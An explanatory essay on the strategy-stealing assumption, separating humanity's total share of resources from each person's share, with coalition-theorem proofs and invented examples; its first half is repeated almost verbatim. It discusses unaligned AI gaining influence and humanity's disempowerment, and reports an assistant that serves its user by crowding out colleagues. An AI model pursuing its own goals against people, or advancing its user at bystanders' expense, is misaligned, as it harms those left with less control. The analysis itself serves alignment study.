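# Humanity's Share and Each Person's Share under Aligned AI

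## Two meanings of "humanity keeps its share"

In discussions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), humanity's share is the fraction of the world's resources that people control, rather than AI systems acting for their own purposes. It is roughly 100% today, because people and the institutions they run own every machine. Many worries about AI are worries that this share will fall, perhaps to almost nothing. One counterargument is that it need not fall by much, as long as people have AI systems on their side that are as capable as the systems they compete with.

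Suppose the reply is right and humanity keeps its share. This could mean that humans together keep the same total share, however it is divided among them, or that each person, firm or government keeps the fraction it holds now. If one family came to own everything that humans own, humanity's total share would be unchanged, but nearly everyone would have lost everything. Writers on AI seldom separate the two claims, mostly because they are writing about the contest between humans and machines rather than the contest among humans.

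### The 99% case

An aligned AI does what the person or group it works for wants, while an unaligned AI pursues goals of its own. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano (2019) starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. He suggests that one might hope 99% of the universe's resources then end up serving what humans like.

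The hope is not obviously reasonable, because a system with 1% of the world's resources and a better plan than anyone else's might end up with most of them. Christiano bases the hope on the assumption in his title: for any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". If that holds, the holders of the other 99% have strategies about as good as any the system could use.

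Flexible influence means resources or power whose use the holder can decide later, such as money, land or computing power. The flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they would want done with a universe. An aligned AI can put its user in a strong position first and ask what the user wants later, so it does not need a finished theory of human values to compete.

The word "stealing" comes from a game theory argument that a player can do well because any good strategy open to the opponent was also open to that player. Christiano told a commenter that he imagined the aligned AI running whatever search for good plans its rival had run, rather than observing the rival and copying it.

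A share is a fraction, and it can shrink while its holder gets richer. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center gives an example in his blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*. An investor with $100 accidentally gives $50 to a competing firm, which triples its money every year while she only doubles hers. Extending his example to ten years gives the investor $51,200, over a thousand times what she kept, but her share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 1.7%. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the term "relative disempowerment" for the same thing happening to humanity, where humans stay wealthy in absolute terms but lose their influence over the economy. That might not trouble someone who cares only about living standards, but it matters to someone who cares about what eventually happens to the universe, because there is only one universe to divide.

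### Defining the two readings

Let there be *n* human holders, and let *h*₁, *h*₂, … , *h*ₙ be their shares. Each share is a fraction of all flexible influence in the world, including whatever AI systems hold for themselves. The human total is

*H* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ

and unaligned AI holds the rest, 1 − *H*. In Christiano's case *H* is 0.99. Now compare the present with some later date.

- **Collective reading:** *H* is the same at the later date as it is now.
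- **Individual reading:** every *h*ᵢ is the same at the later date as it is now.

The individual reading implies the collective one, because a sum cannot change if none of its terms does. The converse does not hold, because fixing *H* fixes only the total of the *n* individual shares. With some eight billion people, those shares can still change a great deal. The example below shows this with four holders. The figures are invented, and each is a percentage of the world's flexible influence.

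| Holder | Now | Later: frozen | Later: equalised | Later: gathered in one hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 24.75 | 99 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 24.75 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 24.75 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 24.75 | 0 |
| **Human total (*H*)** | **99** | **99** | **99** | **99** |
| Unaligned AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The collective reading is true in all three futures, but the individual reading is true only in the frozen one. D makes a sixfold gain in the equalised future and is ruined in the gathered one, and the bottom two rows show neither change.

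If *H* falls, at least one human holder's share has fallen, so both readings are false. If only D's share falls, the individual reading is false, but the collective one may still be true, provided that A, B or C gained what D lost.

Losses within humanity do not require any AI to misbehave. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) deals with AI assistants that work for one user among other people who have their own plans. In one of its examples, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms and the good time slots, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organise its own work. The assistant is aligned in the sense used here because it does what the manager wants. The bystanders are still free to act, but their actions have less effect. The stakes in this example are small, and influence over a calendar is not the same quantity as a fraction of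 the world's resources, but the structure is the same, in that one *h*ᵢ rises and another falls while *H* does not change.

### What "keep" leaves open

Even after choosing between the total and the parts, a reader can take the claim in several ways.

A third claim, between the two readings, is that the distribution of shares keeps its shape while people change places within it. Suppose A and D trade places, so that D holds 60% and A holds 4%. Neither keeps their original share, but the shares sorted from largest to smallest are still 60, 25, 10 and 4%, so inequality is unchanged. If every person's share stays fixed, so does the shape, and if the shape stays fixed, so does the total. Neither implication holds in reverse.

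Owners who want to keep their property care about who holds each share. People who object to a few holding far more than everyone else care about how unequal the shares are, and they would still object if different people held the largest ones. The mathematics behind strategy-stealing does not protect particular owners because of who they are. Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* proves the guarantee for coalitions, in games where the result depends on what players do and not on who they are.

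The arguments concern the long-run future, and people die, so the individual reading also needs a rule for who counts as the same holder over centuries, perhaps the heirs or a trust. The collective reading needs no such rule, because humanity continues as its members change.

**Can keep or will keep.** Under the strategy-stealing assumption, a human group *has* a strategy that would do as well as the unaligned AI's, but the group might not use it. Christiano worries about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. He also accepts that if a person cares less about the long term than the average actor does, that person's preferences will have less influence on it.

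Suppose that C in the table spends the whole 10% on present enjoyment and saves nothing, while the others invest equally well and their holdings stay in proportion. Of what remains, A now has 66.7%, B has 27.8%, D has 4.4% and the unaligned AI has 1.1%. C's share has fallen from 10% to zero, but *H* has fallen only from 99% to 98.9%. C could have kept that share and chose not to. The collective reading, taken as a statement about what will happen, is still nearly true.

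Christiano describes this kind of loss as a one-time advantage for AI systems that care more about the long run, which does not change the basic dynamic. In the comments under his post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, called that too glib. If people would wish on reflection that they had cared more about the long term, a one-time advantage could still make them lose much of the universe's potential value. The example above suggests that Christiano's point holds when people spend little of humanity's share, and Wei Dai's when they spend most of it. With one spendthrift out of four and an AI that starts at 1%, *H* falls by a tenth of a percentage point. If A, B and C all spend everything, only D with 4 parts and the AI with 1 are left, and *H* falls to 80%.

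"Can" becomes "will" for everybody under one condition. Every holder, including the AI, must be able to secure at least its present share whatever the others do, and every holder must actually do so. Because shares add up to one, nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so each holder ends with exactly the share it began with. This fully satisfies the individual reading, though it is less plausible that every holder would secure its share than that every holder could.

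**Forecast or goal.** Wei Dai told Christiano that the word "assumption" in "strategy-stealing assumption" kept making him think Christiano was taking a proposition for granted and deriving things from it, when the real proposal seemed to be that people should work to make it true. Christiano replied that he had meant something to assume for the sake of argument, as when one argues that a certain AI design would turn out acceptably *if* strategy-stealing works. He agreed that the research goal of making it work deserved a better name of its own.

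So a sentence such as "humans will keep 99%" may be a prediction, an aim, or an assumption made for the sake of argument. The three require different evidence, and they differ more for individuals than for the species. Many people would support the aim of keeping *H* high. Far fewer would support the aim of preserving every present fortune's exact fraction of the cosmos forever, and some would actively oppose it. The predictions also differ, because taxes, inheritance, luck and bad investments change individual shares but mostly don't affect the human total.

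Wei Dai also listed alternatives in case strategy-stealing proved a bad goal. One was to gain a big enough advantage to take over the world and stop anyone from building unaligned AI. He did not discuss who would own what afterwards. If the plan succeeded, it would completely protect humanity's total share, but very few people would have the power to decide what to do with it. Someone whose only goal is the collective reading has no objection to this plan.

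### Which reading the authors had in mind

In Christiano's 99% case, the holder is "humans", with no mention of how the share is divided among them. The phrase about resources serving what humans like is vague in the same way. If one person held the entire 99%, the resources would still serve what a human likes, so the hope would literally come true. I doubt anybody would choose to read it that way, but the wording allows it.

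## Two meanings of "humanity keeps its share"

In discussions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), humanity's share is the fraction of the world's resources that people control, as opposed to the fraction that AI systems control for their own purposes. Today it is roughly 100%, since people, or institutions that people run, own every machine. Many worries about AI amount to a fear that this share will fall, perhaps to almost nothing. Some argue that it need not fall by much, as long as people have AI systems on their side that are as capable as the systems they compete with.

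If the reply is right that humanity keeps its share, this could mean either that humanity's total share stays the same, regardless of which people hold it, or that each person, firm or government keeps its current fraction. If one family came to own everything that humans own, humanity's total would be unchanged, but nearly everyone alive would have lost everything. Writers on AI seldom separate the two claims, probably because they are writing about the contest between humans and machines.

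### The 99% case

Here, an aligned AI does what the person or group it works for wants, while an unaligned AI pursues goals of its own. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano (2019) starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. He suggests one might hope that 99% of the universe's resources then end up serving what humans like.

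The hope needs justification, because a system with 1% of the world's resources and a better plan than anyone else's might end up with most of them. Christiano bases the hope on the assumption in his title, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". If this assumption holds, the humans with the other 99% can match any strategy the system uses.

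Flexible influence means resources or power that the holder can decide how to use later. Money, land and computing power are examples. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they would want done with a universe. An aligned AI can put its user in a strong position first and ask what the user wants afterwards, so it does not need a finished theory of human values to compete.

The word "stealing" comes from game theory, where one can sometimes show that a player does well by pointing out that any good strategy available to the opponent was also available to that player. Christiano told a commenter that he imagined the aligned AI running whatever search for good plans its rival had run, rather than observing the rival and copying it.

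A share is a fraction, so it can shrink while its holder gets richer. Mark Xu, who does alignment research at the Alignment Research Center, gives an example in his blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*. An investor with $100 accidentally gives $50 to a competing firm, which triples its money every year while she only doubles hers. Extending his example to ten years, the investor has $51,200, over a thousand times what she kept, but her share of the combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 1.7%. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar outcome for humanity as "relative disempowerment", in which humans stay wealthy in absolute terms but lose influence over the economy. This might not bother someone who cares only about living standards, but it matters more to someone who cares what eventually happens to the universe, because there is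 a fixed amount of it to divide.

### Defining the two readings

Let there be *n* human holders, and let *h*₁, *h*₂, … , *h*ₙ be their shares. Each share is a fraction of all flexible influence in the world, including whatever AI systems hold for themselves. The human total is

*H* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ

and unaligned AI holds the rest, 1 − *H*. In Christiano's case *H* is 0.99. Now compare the present with some later date. Under the collective reading, *H* is the same at the later date as it is now. Under the individual reading, every single *h*ᵢ is the same.

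The individual reading implies the collective one, because a sum cannot change if none of its terms does. The converse is false, because fixing *H* puts only one constraint on *n* numbers. The shares of some eight billion people can change a great deal while their total stays the same. The example below shows this with four holders and invented figures, each a percentage of the world's flexible influence.

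| Holder | Now | Later: frozen | Later: equalised | Later: gathered in one hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 24.75 | 99 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 24.75 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 24.75 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 24.75 | 0 |
| Human total (*H*) | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The collective reading is true in all three futures, but the individual reading is true only in the frozen one. D gains sixfold in the equalised future and is ruined in the gathered one, while the bottom two rows stay the same in both.

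If *H* falls, at least one human holder's share has fallen, so both readings are false. If D's share falls, the individual reading is false, but the collective one may still be true, provided that A, B or C gained what D lost.

Such losses can happen without any AI misbehaving. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) deals with AI assistants that work for one user among other people who have their own plans. In one example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms and the good time slots, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organise their work. The assistant is aligned in the sense used here, since it does what the manager wants. The others are still free to act, but their actions have less effect on what happens. Influence over a calendar is a smaller matter than a fraction of the world's resources, and a different quantity, but in both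 cases one person can gain at another's expense, and a measure of humanity's total would not detect it.

### What "keep" leaves open

Suppose A and D trade places, so that D holds 60% and A holds 4%. Neither has kept their original share, but the shares, sorted from largest to smallest, are still 60, 25, 10 and 4, so measured inequality is unchanged. The claim that the distribution keeps its shape, even if people change places within it, therefore lies between the two readings. It is weaker than the claim that each person keeps their share and stronger than the claim that humanity keeps its total.

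Owners who want to keep their property care about names, while people who object to a few holders having very large shares care about shape and would still object if different holders took those shares. The mathematics behind strategy-stealing does not favor particular names, because Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* proves its guarantee for coalitions in games where the result depends on what players do, not on who they are.

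The arguments concern the long-run future, and people die, so the individual reading also needs a rule for who counts as the same holder over centuries, perhaps a person's heirs or a trust. The collective reading needs no such rule, because humanity continues as its members change.

"Keep" can also mean either what holders can do or what they will do. The strategy-stealing assumption is about what they can do. Under it, a human group has a strategy that would do as well as the unaligned AI's, but this doesn't imply that the group will use it. Christiano worries that people will give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. He also accepts that if someone cares less about the long term than the average actor does, their preferences will have a smaller share in the mixture that shapes it.

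Suppose that C in the table spends the whole 10% on present enjoyment, while the others invest equally well, so their holdings stay in proportion. A now has 66.7% of what remains, B has 27.8%, D has 4.4% and the unaligned AI has 1.1%. *H* has fallen only from 99% to 98.9%, while C's share has fallen from 10% to zero. C could have kept that share but chose not to, and the collective reading, as a prediction, is still nearly true.

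Christiano describes this sort of loss as a one-time advantage for AI systems that care more about the long run, and thinks it doesn't change the basic dynamic. In the comments under the post, Wei Dai called that too glib. He argued that if people would wish on reflection that they had cared more about the long term, a one-time advantage could still lose them much of the universe's potential value. The size of the loss depends heavily on how many people spend everything. If only C does, *H* falls by a tenth of a percentage point. If A, B and C all do, the only remaining holders are D with 4 parts and the AI with 1, and *H* falls to 80%.

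"Can" becomes "will" for everybody under one condition. Every holder, including the AI, must be able to secure at least its present share whatever the others do, and must actually do so. Because shares add up to one, nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so each holder ends with exactly the share it began with. The individual reading then holds in full. Universal effort seems less plausible than universal ability.

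The claim can also be read as either a forecast or a goal. Wei Dai wrote to Christiano that the word "assumption" kept making him think Christiano was taking a proposition for granted and deriving things from it, when Christiano actually seemed to be proposing that people work to make it true. Christiano replied that he had meant something to assume for the sake of an argument, such as an argument that a certain AI design would turn out acceptably *if* strategy-stealing works. He agreed that the research goal of making it work could use a better name.

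A sentence such as "humans will keep 99%" may be a prediction, an aim, or an assumption made for the sake of argument. The prediction and the aim are both harder to defend for individuals than for the species. Taxes, inheritance, luck and bad investments change individual shares but mostly leave the human total unchanged. And many people who would support keeping *H* high would never support the aim that every present fortune should keep its exact fraction of the cosmos forever.

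Wei Dai also listed alternatives in case strategy-stealing proved a bad goal. One was to gain a big enough advantage to take over the world and prevent any unaligned AI from arising. He did not discuss who would own what afterwards, but the plan, if it succeeded, would protect humanity's total share completely and could leave very few people in charge of it. Someone whose only goal is for humanity to keep its share in the collective sense would have no reason to object.

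### Which reading the authors had in mind

In Christiano's 99% case, the holder is "humans", and he hopes that resources will serve what humans like. Neither statement specifies how the resources are divided among people. If one person held the entire 99%, the universe would serve what a human likes, and his hope would be more or less literally fulfilled. Few readers would choose that interpretation, but the wording allows it.

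Christiano was more explicit when he replied to objections from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had argued that Christiano's picture of AI risk required AI systems to extract enormous agency rents, the extra gains an agent makes because its employer cannot fully monitor it. Christiano answered that ordinary rents would be enough. They make AI systems collectively richer, and humans used to be the only superpower, so "as a class we are made worse off when we introduce a competitor". He compared this to the rise of China, which he thought makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless conflict follows. Short of conflict, he wrote, humans lose only relative to AI, "or to humans who are able to leverage AI effectively". He put that last remark in parentheses, having noticed that shares could move between people but not being worried about it.

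Xu also treats humanity's share as a collective total. In his essay, humanity begins with 100% of the power, and the fear is that it ends with roughly none. If humanity mistakenly gives 10% to an AI system, it should divide itself into nine chunks of 10% each, all playing the AI's strategy. By symmetry, no chunk does worse than the AI in expectation, so humanity keeps its 90%. Xu does not ask who lost the other 10%, though under the individual reading somebody did. He compares humanity to a hedge fund that splits into nine smaller funds. Because one person owns all nine, it doesn't matter to her which of them does well, as it would to nine separate owners.

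The words "in expectation" matter here too, because a person can keep the same expected share and still end up with nothing. A lottery could give the whole human 99% to one of the four holders in the table, with chances proportional to their present holdings. A would win with probability 60/99 and D with probability 4/99. Each holder's expected share would equal their present share, but one would end up with the whole 99% and the other three with nothing.

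More recent work on the loss of human power also tends to treat humanity as the holder of that power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term path and of any realistic means of regaining it. The definition does not require that influence to be spread among people in any particular way. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models "humans" as one party bargaining with AI over a share of resources. It also finds that only those who control what the AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage over it. If a handful of companies control those things, they hold the "human leverage" in the model and most humans have none.

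Kulveit and colleagues come closest to addressing both meanings. They define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, "individually or collectively", and they note that the existing debate is often about AI concentrating power in a small group of people. They add the possibility that AI systems gain power at the expense of humans, ending in the disempowerment of "humanity at large", which is a claim about *H*. But several of their mechanisms would hurt most individuals first. They expect labour's share of national income to drift towards zero, and they expect states that live on taxes from AI profits to lose interest in representing their citizens. If people own the profitable machines, both can happen while *H* stays at 100%.

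None of these authors asserts that each person will keep what they have now. The wording of the strategy-stealing assumption can suggest this individual reading because it concerns a "similarly-sized group of humans" and not humanity as a whole. The assumption compares an unaligned AI that has 1% of resources with a human group that has 1%, which could be a mid-sized country, a few very large companies, or some eighty million people picked at random. It does not cover how a group divides what it holds. Even if every such group can keep its share, that does not justify shrinking the group to one member and concluding that each person can keep theirs.

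## What the coalition theorem guarantees to a group and to its members

The idea that a group of people can match an AI of similar size comes from a short piece of game theory by Jessica Taylor. Her result concerns the total that a coalition's members can expect. The guarantee is very strong for humanity as a whole, but it can fall to zero for one person.

### The game

In the theorem's game, *n* players compete for a fixed prize, which here represents all flexible influence over the long-run future. Each player picks an action from the same list without seeing the others' choices. Those actions and an unknown fact about the world, which Taylor calls *X*, determine how the prize is divided. Her example, from an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, is a sun that will turn either green or blue in ten years. Nobody knows which, and anyone buying solar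 panels has to choose between panels that absorb green light and panels that absorb blue.

Player *i*'s share is *s*ᵢ(*X*, *a*₁, … , *a*ₙ), where *a*₁, … , *a*ₙ are the players' actions. In a unit-sum game, no share is negative and the shares always add up to one. The game is symmetric if any two players who swapped actions would also swap shares, leaving everyone else's share unchanged. So no player starts with an advantage, and if all the players choose independently and with the same probabilities, each has an expected share of 1/*n*.

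A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy assigns a probability to each combination of its members' actions, so the members can all act on the result of one coin toss. Different coalitions randomize independently of each other. Taylor proves her theorems about the sum of the expected shares of a coalition's members.

### Copying the opponent

Christiano relies on Taylor's Theorem 2. Let *k* be a whole number greater than 1. If a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players and knows the policy of everyone outside it, it has a policy that gives its members an expected total of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the shares, whatever *X* turns out to be.

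1. Treat everybody outside the coalition as a single opponent with *m* players. Since the coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of all *n* players, *m* is at most *n*/*k*, and the coalition has at least (*k* − 1)*m* players.
2. The coalition forms *k* − 1 groups of *m* players each. If any players remain, they can do whatever they like.
3. In each group, every player takes over the role of one of the opponent's players. The group then draws its actions from the opponent's own policy, independently of the other groups.
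4. There are now *k* blocks of equal size, namely the opponent and its *k* − 1 copies. If the opponent and one of the copies changed places, player for player, every pattern of actions would be exactly as likely as before. By symmetry, all *k* blocks have the same expected total. Call it *e*.
5. The blocks expect *ke* between them. The remaining players cannot get less than zero, and everything adds up to one, so *e* is at most 1/*k*. The opponent therefore expects at most 1/*k*, and the coalition at least 1 − 1/*k*, which is (*k* − 1)/*k*.

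In Christiano's 99% case, *k* is 100. Humanity forms 99 groups, which together with the AI make 100 blocks. Each block has the same expected share, so the AI's is at most 1% and humanity's is at least 99%. The groups do not have to coordinate with each other, because each makes its own random draws.

Whether the theorem also protects the people inside a group depends on how many players the world is divided into. With exactly 100 players, one of them the AI, every human player copies the AI directly and expects a 1% share, the same as they started with. The members, as well as the group, therefore keep their shares on average. But this result depends on the AI being a single player, which leaves only one role to copy.

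The same world can also be divided into 1,000 players, ten of them run by the AI. The AI might plan for nine of its systems to give up everything they have to help the tenth. The AI loses nothing by this, since all ten serve the same goals. Ten people who copy the plan also expect 1% between them, but nine of them lose everything and the tenth gets all of it. The theorem holds in both versions, and humanity's total is the same.

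### When a majority can take everything

By Taylor's Theorem 1, for any number of players and any fraction ε, however small, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition of more than half the players can get at least 1 − ε of the shares, leaving at most ε for everyone else.

To prove this, Taylor builds such a game. Every player names a whole number between 1 and *k*, with *k* large enough that 1/*k* is at most ε. The players who named the most popular number split the prize equally, and the lower number wins a tie. A majority coalition draws one number at random, keeps it secret, and has all its members name it, so that number wins. An outsider has one chance in *k* of having named it too, and an outsider who did gets less than 2/*n* of the prize, because more than half of the players share it. There are fewer than *n*/2 outsiders, so together they expect less than (*n*/2)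 × (2/*n*) × (1/*k*), which is 1/*k*.

With 100 players and 1,000 numbers, a coalition of 51 gets more than 99.9% of the prize on average, leaving less than 0.1% for the other 49 combined. If all the players are people, humanity gets 100% however the prize is divided. The coalition could also consist of 50 people and one AI. The mathematics does not require the human players to be on the same side, and the copying theorem covers only members of the larger coalition.

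A single person facing all the others does even worse. In the number game, that person expects 1/*k* of an equal share, where *k* is the count of available numbers. With 100 players and 1,000 numbers, that is 0.001% of the total instead of 1%.

This worst case matters because it determines what a person can count on. Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) study symmetric games in which one player faces a coalition of all the others in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*. The most that the lone player can guarantee, whatever the others do, is the result against a coalition whose members coordinate using shared random draws. They write that games in which no such coalition gains anything are somewhat rare.

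One of their examples needs no secrecy. In "odd man in", three players each choose "one" or "two", and a player who differs from the other two collects from both of them. Rescaled so that the payoffs are shares, the odd player takes the whole prize, and if all three match they get a third each. Suppose two players form a pair and announce that one will play "one" and the other "two". The third player has to match one of them, which makes the other the odd one, so the third player gets exactly zero every time. (So does the partner whom the third player matched.)

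In "odd man out" the player who differs loses instead, and the two who match get half the prize each. To gain an advantage, two players who team up have to toss a coin privately and both play the result. The third player then guesses right half the time and expects a sixth of the prize instead of a third. If the partners can agree on probabilities but must toss separate coins, the third player can expect a third again. So how much a coalition can take from a lone player depends on the game and on how well the coalition's members can communicate.

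Nobody owns as much as half of the world, so each person is a minority against everyone else. In the previous section, the individual reading was fully true if every holder could secure its present share whatever the others did, and did so. No single player can secure its share regardless of the others in the number game or in either three-player game.

A person can lose everything only if a coalition of all the others forms, and its members may have reasons not to join. Suppose three rulers hold unequal amounts of power and any two of them could remove the third. Once the third is gone, the stronger of the remaining two can turn on the weaker. The weaker one may foresee this and refuse to take part, so all three stay. This gives some protection, but it depends on a particular balance of power and on other people's caution.

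### How the model treats rich people

Taylor assumes that all players are equal, but real holders have different amounts of resources. The usual fix is to count each unit of resources as one player, which makes a rich person a coalition of many players with a single owner.

The four invented holders from the previous section have 60, 25, 10 and 4% of the world's influence, and the AI has 1%. In a world of 100 players, A, the largest holder, controls 60, which is a majority. If everybody else joins forces against A, they form an opponent with 40 players. A's 60 players have room for only one copy of that opponent, so *k* is 2 and the theorem guarantees A 50%, not 60%. The other three holders have no guarantee against the rest of the world. If all four people act together against the AI, they can expect 99% between them, but the theorem does not determine how they divide it.

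Counting wealth in players also reveals an advantage of being rich that percentages don't show. A owns all sixty of A's players, so A does not care which of them ends up with the winnings. Sixty people with one player each hold the same 60% and have the same guarantee as a group, but they have to agree on who takes which role and who gets what afterwards. Someone who owns nothing has no player in the game.

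### A majority that loses part of its share

A majority cannot always keep its proportional share. Some of its members can copy whatever the smaller side does, but the remaining members may lose more than the copying members gain. A game with five players and two colours shows how this can happen.

Each of five players starts with 20% and picks red or blue. Those who picked the less popular colour split everything equally. If all five pick the same colour, they keep 20% each. Suppose two players form a pair and the other three form a trio. One member of the pair picks red and the other picks blue, and the trio can see this before it chooses.

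If the trio picks red, blue and blue, there are two reds and three blues in all. The two reds get 50% each. One is in the pair and the other is in the trio, so each side gets 50%. Within the trio, the members get 50%, 0% and 0%. Each side also gets 50% if the trio picks two reds and one blue. If the trio's members all pick the same colour, that colour has four players, and the pair's member on the other colour takes the entire prize. So the trio can get at most 50%, although it began with 60%.

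That is the amount Theorem 2 guarantees. The trio has three fifths of the players, which is at least one half but less than two thirds, so *k* is 2 and the guarantee is one half. Two members of the trio copy the pair, and the copying argument does not cover the third. The colour game also shows that Taylor's bound cannot be improved for a coalition of three against two.

The next table gives the total that each possible coalition can secure in this game, even if everyone else unites against it.

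| Players acting together | Share they start with | Share they can secure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

A lone player cannot secure anything, because the other four can pick two reds and two blues, and whichever colour the fifth player chooses then becomes the more popular one. Two players together can secure more than their proportional share, but three together cannot secure all of theirs.

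More generally, if the coalition has room for *q* whole copies of its opponent, the theorem guarantees it *q*/(*q* + 1) of the shares. Versions of the game with more colours show that this bound is exact for other sizes too. With 300 players, a coalition of 199 has 66.3% of the players but is guaranteed only 50% of the shares, because it has room for only one copy of its 101 opponents. If one more player joins the coalition, two copies of the remaining 100 fit, and the guarantee rises to 66.7%.

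For humanity against a small AI, the difference between the guarantee and a proportional share is negligible. At exactly 99% there are 99 copies and no spare players, so the guarantee is fully proportional. Just below 99% only 98 copies fit, and the guarantee is 98/99, or 98.99%, so the group loses about a hundredth of a percentage point. That loss still matters to the particular people who bear it, because a hundredth of a percent of the world is far more than most people own.

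### What would protect each member

The trio could decide by lottery who picks red. Random roles do not change a coalition's total, because in a symmetric game members who swap actions just swap shares, but they give each member an equal chance of every role. Each member of the trio then expects a third of 50%, or 16.7%. This is better than a two-in-three chance of being told to lose, but still less than the 20% each started with.

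When the numbers divide evenly, assigning roles by lottery extends the guarantee to every member in expectation. A coalition with exactly (*k* − 1)/*k* of the *n* players expects at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize. Divided equally among its members, that is at least 1/*n* each, the same share they had before. In the world of 1,000 players, each of the 990 human players would expect at least 0.1%, and a person with thirty players would expect at least 3%.

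But in the plan where one player in ten gets everything, each person with a single player has a 10% chance of a 1% share and a 90% chance of nothing. Someone who owns 300 of the players will probably have about 30 winners and end up close to the 30% they started with. The lottery is therefore much riskier for a small holder than for a large one.

Transfers of influence within the trio can remove that risk. The trio's winner could give a 16.7% share to each of the other two, leaving all three with 16.7% for certain. This requires that influence can be transferred after the game and that the winner actually transfers it. The transfers cannot raise the trio's total above 50%.

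Shah and Marden (2023), in *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games*, study transfers that allies make before a contest instead of after it. In a Blotto game, players spread limited budgets over several battlefields. Two players who face the same adversary can publicly transfer budgets and battlefields to each other. Shah and Marden show that in almost all cases some joint transfer of budgets and battlefields leaves both allies strictly better off than fighting alone. This result does not guarantee each ally a fixed fraction of the world.

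A bigger difficulty in the colour game is that two members of the trio can do better by dropping the third. One picks red and the other blue, just as the opposing pair does, and they agree to share whatever they win. That makes two reds and two blues, so whichever colour the fifth player picks becomes the more popular one. Each pair gets 50%, or 25% per person, and the fifth player gets nothing. The three former trio members still have 50% between them.

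However the five players agree to divide the total, some pair will have a reason to break away. Any two players can secure 50% for themselves, so a stable division would have to give every pair at least 50%. The two smallest shares would then total at least 50%. At most one player could have less than 25%, so the other three shares would total at least 75%. That makes at least 125%, but there is only 100% to divide. Anyone who keeps their 20% does so because the others can't or won't form a pair that would gain by breaking away.

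Two players may fail to form an alliance even when it would help both. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, generated 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two actions, and fixed the behaviour of one "stubborn" player. In 54% of the games, the other two then faced a social dilemma, in which both would gain from cooperating but each had a reason not to.

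They then looked at how simple learning programs behave in two such games. In one of them, which has the same rules as odd man in, the stubborn player always takes the same action. If exactly one of the other two matches it, the one who doesn't match wins everything, so two partners who tossed a shared coin to decide who matches could each expect half the prize. If the partners choose independently with the same probability, they do best by each matching the stubborn player three quarters of the time, and each can then expect three eighths of the prize. The learning programs instead both tended towards never matching the stubborn player, who then won everything.

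If both programs had copied the stubborn player, all three would have matched, and the pair would have received the two thirds between them that Taylor's theorem guarantees. Training led them away from this safe option. Hughes and colleagues propose letting the programs make contracts with each other about what they will do. In a toy model of economic competition, programs that could make contracts did better than those that could not. This evidence comes from simple learners in small games. More capable AI systems might well see the obvious alliance, but they would still need some way of holding each other to it.

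### What copying requires

The proof of Theorem 2 uses the opponent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it acts. The coalition does not need to see which action the opponent takes, and if *X* plays no part in the game, or if everyone knows it, the coalition does not need to know the policy either. This last point follows from the minimax theorem, which Hughes and colleagues give as the basis for work on two-player zero-sum games. In any finite game of that kind, each side has a strategy that guarantees it a certain value whatever the other does. Here the two sides are the coalition and its opponent. Since the coalition can get (*k* − 1)/*k* against any policy it knows, it must also have a single policy that gets at least as much against all of them. The trio's red, blue and blue is one such policy, because it gets 50% or 100% whatever the pair picks.

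This no longer holds when *X* is unknown, because a policy that works well under a green sun may fail under a blue one. Knowing what the opponent will do makes up for not knowing *X*. In Taylor's solar panel example, 60% of the panels people buy absorb green light. An AI whose user has no opinion about the sun should put 60% of the user's panel budget into green panels and 40% into blue ones. A user with 1% of the world's panel budget then produces 1% of the energy whether the sun turns green or blue. If this user bought only green panels while everyone else still bought 60% green, the user's share would be about 1.7% under a green sun and zero under a blue one.

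So a person can keep pace with their rivals without knowing anything about the future of the sun, provided they can find out how those rivals are betting. Taylor's post extends this to discount rates and to views about which parts of the universe are best to colonise, since these also determine what kind of power an agent collects. An AI needs an estimate of its rival's "effective priors", the beliefs that the rival's behaviour implies.

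That is a weaker requirement than a correct view of the future, but it may still be hard to meet because a rival has every reason to hide its plans. Christiano hopes to avoid the problem by giving people AI systems that already have all the information unaligned systems have about which resources will be useful.

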